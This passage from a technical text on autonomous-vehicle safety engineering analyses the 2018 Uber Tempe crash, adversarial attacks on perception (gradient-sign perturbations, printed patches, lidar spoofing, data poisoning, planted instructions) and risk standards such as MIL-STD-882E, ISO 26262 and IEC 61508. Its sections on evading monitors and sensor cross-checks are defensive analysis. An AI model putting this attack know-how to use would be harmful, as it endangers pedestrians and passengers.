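| Unrepresentative or mislabelled data | None; output looks normal | An independent sensor disagrees |
| Out-of-distribution input | Often unusual image properties; perhaps none in concept drift | Input outside the range of the training data |
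| Error with high confidence | Misleading or missing score | An independent sensor disagrees |
| Software or hardware fault | Usually clear; weak for altered memory | Missing report or failed self-test |
| Lost communications | Clear if messages carry numbers and times | No fresh message within a set time |
| Misuse or over-reliance | Only if something monitors people | Overload, or operator looking away |
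| Change after an update | Version number; behaviour may look normal | None from the version number alone; compare versions before release |

Faults that also occur in conventional software leave the clearest traces. For three of the eight origins of failure, the only trigger in the table is disagreement with an independent sensor. A deliberate attack can leave as little trace as these three.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

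On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, although none of its sensors or systems had reported a failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The SUV was travelling at about 71 km/h (44 mph) on a dry, lit road at night. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

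| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | None yet | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | SUV leaves a curve; an attentive driver could now notice her |
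| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Stationary or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second braking delay starts |
| About 1.0 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Operator looks up |
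| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Operator takes the wheel |

The SUV hit her at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's software detected the woman early enough to stop but failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed, so it treated her as a new object each time. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path.

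The specification also didn't properly account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. The software could predict such a path from a person's movement only if it consistently labelled them a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

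The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then withheld braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" to avoid violent braking for false alarms, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits, not merely to reduce the impact.

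A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 50 or 55 km/h, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, immediate braking would have reduced it to about 35 km/h.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation of the crash with its own system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was going slightly faster than 69 km/h, the maximum speed at which Volvo's pedestrian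 braking was meant to work. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down significantly before hitting it.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control within three seconds of an audible alert that the system was disengaging. Alerts could therefore get her attention, but at that speed of response, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late. A data-recording fault would have caused the system to disengage with an alert, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, but repeated changes in the system's label for the pedestrian did not.

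### Protections that failed together

The crash can be written as a small fault tree:

*collision = path predicted too late AND hard braking withheld AND Volvo braking off AND operator looking away*

The four conditions were linked, so the fact that all four had to occur together is less reassuring than if they had been independent. Turning on Uber's system switched off Volvo's automatic braking, put the one-second delay into effect, and left the operator mainly watching a system that usually worked, which people do badly. Safety during the delay depended on her acting, but she had no alert to tell her when. Uber had also cut the crew from two to one in the autumn of 2017, and supervisors rarely checked the videos from the camera facing the operator.

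The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. These findings seem fair as an account of the crash, but they would be a poor basis for designing a fallback, because research cited by the NTSB shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse when it rarely fails.

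A monitor that linked the changing labels to one object might have raised the alarm about three seconds before impact. Its value as a trigger depends on how often the labels of harmless objects changed in the same way, because too many false alarms would have recreated the problem that led Uber to add the delay.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. It removed the delay and put a second person back in the vehicle. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already understood.

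### What two published lists leave out

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* groups causes under eight headings: fairness, privacy, degree of automation and control, complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. Hardware was added after a comparison with investigations of fatal accidents showed that a draft lacked it. The taxonomy expressly leaves out legal risks. It covers human supervisors under the automation heading, but it has no heading for how a company staffs and checks that supervision, which mattered a great deal in Tempe.

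Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 "AI hazards", by which they mean root causes rather than dangerous conditions. They classify each one by the stage of development or use at which it arises, whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and whether it concerns the AI software or the wider application. This makes their list more useful for deciding who should act and when. It includes developer mistakes that are easy to miss under the eight headings, such as using test data for training. But it has no entries for lost communications, hardware faults during operation or faults introduced by an update. They call the list initial and say it mainly covers deep neural networks. They illustrated their method on a power-grid fault detector, using four hours of interviews with its lead data scientist and domain expert, so there is little evidence yet of how many hazards the method would catch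 in ordinary use.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a follow-up by Schnitzer, Kilian and Roessner (2024), proposes building safety cases by systematically demonstrating that AI-specific weaknesses are absent. This will be hardest for causes such as mislabelled data, where a flawed test can seem to show that there is no problem.

Either list could have led Uber's engineers to question the specification and the operator's role, but neither has an entry for one protection switching off another. An STPA control diagram would have been more likely to expose that problem, because it would have shown Uber's software and Volvo's system both sending commands to the same brakes.

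## Adversarial perturbations and other attacks as causes of harm

Low sun, wrong labels and flipped memory bits cause accidental failures. An attacker can cause many of the same failures deliberately and time them to do the most harm. Learned components are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, a kind of attack with no close equivalent in ordinary software. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that a person would hardly notice but that makes the component give a completely different answer.

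### How a perturbation works

A camera image reaches the detector as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The attacker looks for a small change to that list, written δ, that raises the model's loss L, the measure of error that engineers reduce during training. A limit ε on the change to any single number keeps the picture looking normal. The simplest method takes one step:

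δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value in the image x, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy detector with illustrative numbers shows the effect. It takes a four-pixel image, multiplies each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero.

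| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.3 (person) |
| δ, with ε = 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.4 |
| Changed image | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.1 (nobody) |

When a person is present, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. The score drops by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. There are 16 ways to raise or lower four pixels by 0.05, and only this one takes the score below zero, so random noise of the same size would rarely push it that low.

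The difference between the effect of an attack and that of random noise grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. In a linear classifier whose weights are all the same size, an attack on such an image would shift the score about 390 times as far as typical random noise of equal strength, because the attack's small changes all move the score in the same direction, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

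Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient is reliable only close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested the one-step attack and PGD on small single-camera cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the car's software and knew the whole model. The one-step attack caused moderate steering errors and required little computation. PGD caused substantial errors and also slowed the car's processing, because the car's computer had to calculate every step.

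Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a monitor could recognise attacks by the traces of extra calculation they leave on the car's computer. The monitor would miss a pattern that someone computed in advance and printed, because the car's computer would have nothing extra to calculate.

An attacker who cannot see inside the model cannot compute its gradients directly. Such attackers usually create a perturbation using a similar public model and hope that it also works on the target, an effect researchers call transfer.

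### Routes of attack

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished system, and also sorts them by the attacker's aims, knowledge and access. The main ways to attack the shuttle would be the following.

| Route | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
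| Digital change | Altered images between the camera and the detector | Access to the shuttle's software or network |
| Physical object | A printed pattern on a jacket | A printer, and a model to practise on |
| Sensor spoofing | Laser pulses that erase a person from the lidar's readings | Special equipment near the route |
| Poisoned training data | Pictures in which people beside a yellow sticker have the label "background" | A way to add or alter training data |
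| Planted instructions | A sign telling a language-driven shuttle that the road ahead is clear | Something the machine will read |

A printed pattern has to work at many distances, at many angles and in different light, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers fixed an A4 sheet to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them completely when it carried the pattern. The test measured only the detector, not whether a car would brake. *FlyTrap* (2025) went further by using a patterned umbrella to draw camera drones, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir, dangerously close to the person they were following.

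*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes sensor spoofing as an attack that uses hardware to fabricate or inject signals while the sensor is collecting data. For example, a delayed laser echo makes a wall appear at the wrong distance, and false GPS signals can lead a vehicle off its route.

Poisoning is the deliberate form of the mislabelling described earlier. The detector in the table would pass every test in which nobody stands beside a yellow sticker. Relabelling a random sample of the pictures might also miss the poisoning if the attacker needed to alter only a few.

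Planted instructions exploit the fact that language models have difficulty separating their operator's instructions from other text. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a related attack, in which a visually subtle patch made GPT-4o, a general model that handles images and text, report a stop sign that was not there. The patch changed what the model perceived and gave it no written instructions, so this is better evidence about perception than about planted instructions.

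### When a wrong answer moves the vehicle

A detector that misses a person in one image has failed, but the shuttle may still brake in time because another image follows a tenth of a second later. Most driving systems also have a tracker, which keeps an object in the record between detections. It typically starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row, so isolated misses have no effect on an established track.

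In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide STOP signs from detectors also make a self-driving car run them. They printed STOP signs with published attack patterns, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and randomly dropped its detections at the measured rates. The five attacks hid the sign from the detectors about 45 per cent of the time on average, and the most effective did so 71 per cent of the time. Yet the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

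The attacks mostly worked at distances that did not matter for stopping the car. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the patterns still left the sign visible in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign while the car could still stop in time. When the researchers redesigned the attacks for the distances that mattered, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The tracker had withstood attacks designed without regard to it, which is a weaker result than withstanding an attacker who knows about it.

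People were less well protected than signs. A published T-shirt pattern caused collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs in its original form and in 82 per cent after it was redesigned. Averaged over the three detectors, the results depended strongly on speed.

| Speed | Collisions, published pattern | Collisions, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 53% | 93% |
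| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 80% | 97% |

The shuttle travels at about 25 km/h, so it would probably have more margin than any of these cars. But the redesigned pattern removed most of the margin the slowest car had against the published one.

The simulation may understate the danger in one respect, because it dropped each detection independently. The angle and the light change slowly, so real misses tend to come in runs. If a pattern hides someone in 60 per cent of frames, six independent misses in a row would occur only 5 per cent of the time, but clustering could make such runs common. However, the attackers had full knowledge of the detectors, which an outsider would rarely have.

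### Memory in commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested three published methods of hiding signs on four popular commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers generated the patterns on public detectors, drove past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two hid a STOP sign from one model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

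Part of the reason may be that three of the four models remember a sign until they have passed it. In one test, the researchers showed a sign for one second, removed it for a minute, and then drove on, and these cars still registered it. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed throughout the approach. To create a false sign, a single success is enough. Suppose the approach contains *m* intervals in which the car could register a sign, and the attack works in each with probability *f*, independently:

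- a hidden sign stays hidden with probability *f*ᵐ;
- a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the probabilities are 3 and 97 per cent. The researchers applied this reasoning to measurements at different distances and estimated that one attack, which hid the sign in 57 per cent of frames, would succeed 6.6 per cent of the time against a car with such a memory.

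Memory can be only part of the explanation. The fourth car resisted every attack without such a memory for STOP signs, and the car that was fooled had one. The maker of the fooled car may have used a detector more like the public ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported consistent success against a commercial system in real driving, so results evidently depend a great deal on the car.

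Memory has the same two effects in the shuttle. If the controller retains a pedestrian detection from a second ago, a pattern that hides the pedestrian only at close range will not make the shuttle drive on. But the controller will also retain a false detection, and the shuttle may brake hard while passengers are standing.

### Lidar, shared data and learned planners

Later stages of a driving system can strengthen an error as well as filter it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how a false sensor reading would have to pass through tracking, prediction and planning before it affected the vehicle's movement. In one example, attackers use laser pulses to create a ghost vehicle. A ghost within five metres would cause hard braking directly, but it is hard to place one that close. A moving ghost further away is more feasible. The tracker registers it,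 the prediction software projects its path in front of the real vehicle, and the real vehicle brakes hard unnecessarily. The analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

Attackers can also remove real objects from a lidar's readings. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that tracks a passing vehicle and fires laser pulses into its lidar. Against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, the device removed objects with at least 96 per cent success from 110 metres away until the vehicle was 20 metres away, about its braking distance. Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle running Autoware, a popular driving system, and the vehicle failed to detect a mock car in front of it and crashed into it. They ran this test at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site, so they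 have not demonstrated that the attack causes a crash at high speed.

Some newer systems have no separate tracker and use one learned model to plan a path from the sensor data. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners using recorded drives. The share of one planner's paths with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. A patch with a random texture caused no systematic deterioration, so the optimised pattern caused the damage. The recorded scenes did not change in response to the planner's choices, so the test could not show whether the planner would have recovered a moment later.

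Attackers can also target vehicles through shared data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes simulations in which false data made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the victim vehicle's lane. In four of ten cases, the victim braked late. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5, and in the worst case to 0.1 seconds at 22 km/h.

Comparing total collisions can hide the harm an attack causes. In the simulations of *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), a false speed report made a vehicle accelerate and hit the stationary sender at 6.57 metres per second. A combined attack produced the same total number of collisions as normal traffic, but the researchers linked seven of them to the attack.

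### Rating effort instead of frequency

The shuttle's risk estimate assumes that people cross without regard to the detector's weaknesses. An attacker needs to cross only once, and can choose a wet evening and wear a pattern that hides a person nearly every time. The AND gate in the fault tree also offers less protection, because one person can make both sensors fail together. A pattern that works on one shuttle may work the next day on every shuttle with the same detector, so three years without an attack are weak evidence that the fourth will be free of them.

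Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts rate how easily someone could carry out an attack. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, explains that attackers choose the path that takes the least effort rather than acting at random. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes four ratings, from high for attacks that take little effort to very low for those that take a great deal. The standard allows three rating methods, the most detailed of which uses five factors. Documentation from No Magic, a maker of engineering software, describes giving each factor a number and adding the numbers up.

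The numbers and cut-offs below are illustrative and differ from the standard's own. A higher total means more effort. A total of 0 to 9 counts as high feasibility, 10 to 19 as medium, 20 to 29 as low, and 30 or more as very low.

| Factor | Lamp aimed at the camera | Printed pattern | Home-built lidar device | Lidar device bought ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
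| Specialist expertise | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the shuttle | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 13 | 29 | 12 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Low | Medium |

If several attacks lead to the same hazard, the rating is based on the easiest one. Shielding the camera against lamps would lower the rating only from high to medium, because an attacker could still use the printed pattern. The last column shows why the rating needs regular review. Once somebody sells a working device, the attack becomes much easier, even if there have been no attacks yet.

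The analysts combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value for each threat scenario. According to Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues, a decision to reduce the risk leads to a "cybersecurity goal", and a decision to share or retain it leads to a "cybersecurity claim".

A feasibility rating seems a better basis for decisions than an invented probability, but it doesn't account for motive, and somebody with a grudge against the company may put up with a lot of effort. A rating of "medium" also can't be added to an estimate of 0.37 collisions a year, so the shuttle's engineers would do better to keep the two estimates side by side than to combine them into one number.

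### Threats in the hazard log

Cybersecurity analysis starts from threats and safety analysis starts from hazards, so connections between the two can easily be missed. Engineers call an assessment that joins them "security-informed safety", a term that Khlaaf also uses. The safety team checks whether someone could deliberately bring about the causes of each hazard, while the security team traces each threat to the hazards it could create. According to BSI, the British standards body, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on AI and functional safety includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

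The man with the lamp now gets his own row in the shuttle's hazard log (illustrative).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Shuttle does not brake for a person in its path |
| Threat scenario | Somebody aims a bright lamp at the camera as a pedestrian steps off the kerb |
| Attack feasibility | High: a shop-bought lamp and no knowledge of the shuttle |
| Severity | Same as for low sun: a collision at up to 7 m/s |
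| Protection that still works | Lidar, which does not use the camera's image |
| Fallback trigger and fallback | Same as for low sun: lidar shows an object that the detector misses, and the lidar unit applies the brakes |
| What the attacker can still do | Stop the shuttle repeatedly |
| Reopen the row if | Somebody publishes or sells an easier attack, or the fallback starts because of a lamp |

To stop pranksters, the security team might want the shuttle to ignore any radio command without a valid digital signature, but the safety team would worry that an expired certificate could then block a genuine order to stop. One solution is to require the signature for "set off again" but not for "stop". Strangers could then still halt the shuttle but not move it.

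### Attacks on the monitor and the fallback trigger

The protection in both the low-sun row and the lamp row depends on the lidar disagreeing with the camera. If a printed pattern hides a man from the camera while a roadside device removes him from the lidar's readings, both sensors show an empty road and the fallback never starts. Agreement between sensors is therefore much weaker evidence of safety under attack than in normal service.

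Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar problem with false objects. Cross-checks between camera and lidar catch many attacks when the false laser points clearly contradict the camera image, but carefully placed points can pass. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked lidars with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. According to the abstract, the interference can reach the lidar's internal monitoring sensors as well as its receiving circuit, so self-tests may not help either.

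A monitor might still detect a removal attack from the gap it leaves in the lidar data. One version of the attack by Sato and colleagues removed over 96 per cent of the laser points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, where a working lidar would normally show some road surface. The shuttle could treat such a gap as a failure and stop, but this would give the same attacker an easier way to stop the shuttle at will.

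An attacker may only want to stop a service. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Similar tactics could stop the shuttle. If the remote operator needs, say, three minutes to check the video and restart a shuttle, 20 false alarms an hour would take up all the operator's time, and any other shuttle that needed help would have to wait.

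Needless fallbacks can also hurt people. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) warns that a false vehicle five to eight metres ahead could make a fast-moving car brake hard enough to injure its passengers. Over time, the company may also get tired of the false alarms and weaken the trigger. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe came about for a similar reason, although nobody was causing those false alarms on purpose.

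Requiring several consecutive readings before starting the fallback is a reasonable remedy for random glitches but a poor one against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of creating a false object in each lidar reading, and the shuttle takes ten readings a second. If one reading is enough to start the fallback, the attacker will almost certainly succeed within a second. If the fallback requires three in a row, the chance within a second falls to 51 per cent, but an attacker who continues for ten seconds is again almost certain to succeed. The two extra readings also delay every genuine stop by 0.2 seconds, or 1.4 metres at 7 metres per second.

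### What each defence lets the analyst claim

In adversarial training, engineers generate perturbations during training and teach the model to answer correctly despite them. An analyst can then state how often the detector missed people under specific attacks of a given size, but that rate may not hold for untested attacks. *Off the Rails* found that the planner hardened by training on altered images resisted printed-style patches best but remained highly vulnerable to digital perturbations. This evidence is only suggestive, because training on altered images is a milder measure than adversarial training.

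A certified robustness radius supports a stronger claim because it is a proven distance around a particular input within which no perturbation can change the model's answer. For the toy detector, the radius is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.3 / 8 = 0.0375. No attack with ε = 0.03 can therefore succeed. The attack that succeeded used ε = 0.05, which is larger than the radius.

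Such a simple calculation is rarely possible for large networks. A common substitute, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer. This gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence. With 100 copies of every image, the shuttle's detector would have to process 1,000 images a second instead of ten.

The certificate also does not cover every attack. A printed pattern changes a small part of the image by far more than a tight limit on every pixel allows, and lidar spoofing does not change the image at all. The certificate proves that the detector's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. If the detector misses the man in front of the low sun, a certificate would only confirm that it will keep missing him. Some certified defences are designed for patches. In 2023 Wang, Luo and colleagues called for tests of how such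 guarantees affect a whole driving system, and left that to future work.

Test results for attack detectors need similar caution. The detector in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* caught the attack in all 22 simulated runs. Even if attacks varied at random, that result would be compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a miss rate of up to 13 per cent, and an attacker who studies the detector won't choose attacks at random.

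Using different kinds of sensor lets the analyst claim that an attack takes more effort. To hide a person from the camera and the lidar in separate ways, an attacker would need both the printed pattern and the roadside device. This is at least as hard as using the device alone, so the feasibility in the illustrative table falls from medium to low. The claim no longer holds once ready-made devices go on sale, or if a single object can fool both sensors. Because of this second possibility, Wang, Luo and colleagues call lidar cross-checks helpful but not a fundamental defence. The claim also doesn't justify multiplying the two sensors' miss rates, because those rates came from tests in which nobody was trying to make the sensors fail.

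## How consequences are estimated and fallbacks are required

The shuttle's hazard log still has the word "open" in the risk field, because nobody has redone the estimate for 7 metres per second. To fill it in, the engineers first need to know how often the detector would miss someone when it matters. They count conflicts, meaning encounters in which the shuttle will hit a person unless it brakes. Suppose there are two an hour, averaged over the day, and the detector misses one person in 10,000. That gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses an hour, or 0.8 a year if the shuttle runs for 4,000 hours. (As before, all the shuttle's figures are illustrative.)

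The engineers must then use this frequency and the severity of a collision to set the required reliability of the monitor and the fallback. Military, automotive and industrial engineers do this in different ways.

### Severity classes and the risk matrix

A risk matrix sorts hazards by severity and probability. A widely used one appears in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Khlaaf recommends this standard as a basis for AI. The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which includes a first set of changes. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, and critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. It is marginal if an injury could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible if any injury would be less serious than that.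 The standard has similar criteria for financial loss and environmental damage.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
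| Improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The probability bands come from an optional appendix, and analysts must choose a unit, such as an hour or a lifetime, before they can apply them. A collision at 7 metres per second could kill, so the shuttle belongs in the first column. Its probability of a dangerous miss is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is "remote" and makes the risk serious. Over a ten-year life of 40,000 hours, the same shuttle would have eight dangerous misses, which is "frequent" and makes the risk high. The coloured square in the matrix doesn't show which unit the analysts used. The Department of Defense allows either but requires each programme to document its numerical definitions.

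The bands also differ in width. "Remote" spans a factor of a thousand, so a protection that cut the shuttle's hourly rate by a factor of a hundred would leave the shuttle in the same square.

The matrix helps a team decide what to fix first and who must approve the remaining risk, but it does not specify how reliable a fallback must be. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly criticizes the military standard for having little on mitigation strategies matched to the level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the automotive standard.

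The Department of Defense's standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. For software, analysts therefore combine severity with the amount of control the software has, instead of with probability. The shuttle's detector controls the brakes but leaves time for an independent mechanism, the lidar, to intervene, so it counts as "semi-autonomous". Because the severity is catastrophic, the detector falls in the most demanding class, where the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and test safety in depth. If the team skips any of this, the programme manager must either pay for the work or submit the hazard for acceptance as a high risk.

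This is sensible for the braking controller but much less useful for the detector, because an engineer could read all of the detector's code without learning anything about how it performs in low sun.

An appendix to the standard offers a cruder test that suits learned components better. Analysts count how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent a catastrophic or critical accident after a software defect appears. The risk is high if there are none, serious if there is one, medium if there are two and low if there are three. The shuttle has one, the lidar, and may have none in heavy rain.

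### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers use ISO 26262, which replaces the single probability with two ratings. Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability (C1 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

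| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless shuttle on its usual loop | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Same loop, with an attendant who can brake | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Driverless, on a fenced track where people are rare | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

The attendant in the second row lowers the required level by one step just by being aboard. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching her phone, so the company should have to show that an attendant would brake in time.

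The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the part. It also sets a target for random hardware failures, which for level D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. The detector's rate of dangerous misses is 20,000 times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. The two rates are almost unrelated because the target covers only hardware failures, so the company could meet level D for all its electronics and still have that many dangerous misses.

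### Integrity levels and the shuttle's target

Industrial engineers start by asking how likely a protection is to fail when it is needed, which they call its probability of failure on demand. They group these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics and software, sets these bands for protections needed no more than once a year.

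| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

At 0.8 dangerous misses a year, the shuttle just qualifies for this table. (For more frequent demands, the standard has bands of failures per hour.)

This method does produce a required reliability. Suppose the company decides to tolerate 10⁻⁶ collisions an hour, or one every 250 years for each shuttle. Dividing this target by the rate of dangerous misses gives 10⁻⁶ / (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.005. The monitor and fallback, as a combined system, may therefore fail in no more than one in 200 dangerous misses. That is a success rate of 99.5 per cent, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

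The planned design falls well short. If the lidar monitor catches 90 per cent of the misses and the emergency stop then works 99 per cent of the time, together they succeed in 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1 per cent of cases. The remaining failure probability of 0.109 is too high even for SIL 1, and it leaves about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour, or one in about 11 years. The earlier figure of 27 years covered only dusk and assumed that braking never failed.

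The sum also helps in deciding where to spend money. A perfect emergency stop would lower the rate only from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, because nearly all the remaining collisions involve people the lidar doesn't detect.

### When one cause disables the monitor too

The calculation so far assumes that whatever fooled the detector has no effect on the lidar. Let *c* be the share of misses whose cause also blinds the monitor, *m* the share of the other misses that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of fallbacks that work. The collision rate is then

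2 × 10⁻⁴ × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *mf*)]

| Monitor (*m*) | Fallback (*f*) | Shared cause (*c*) | Collisions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.75% | 99.75% | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 99% | 10% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
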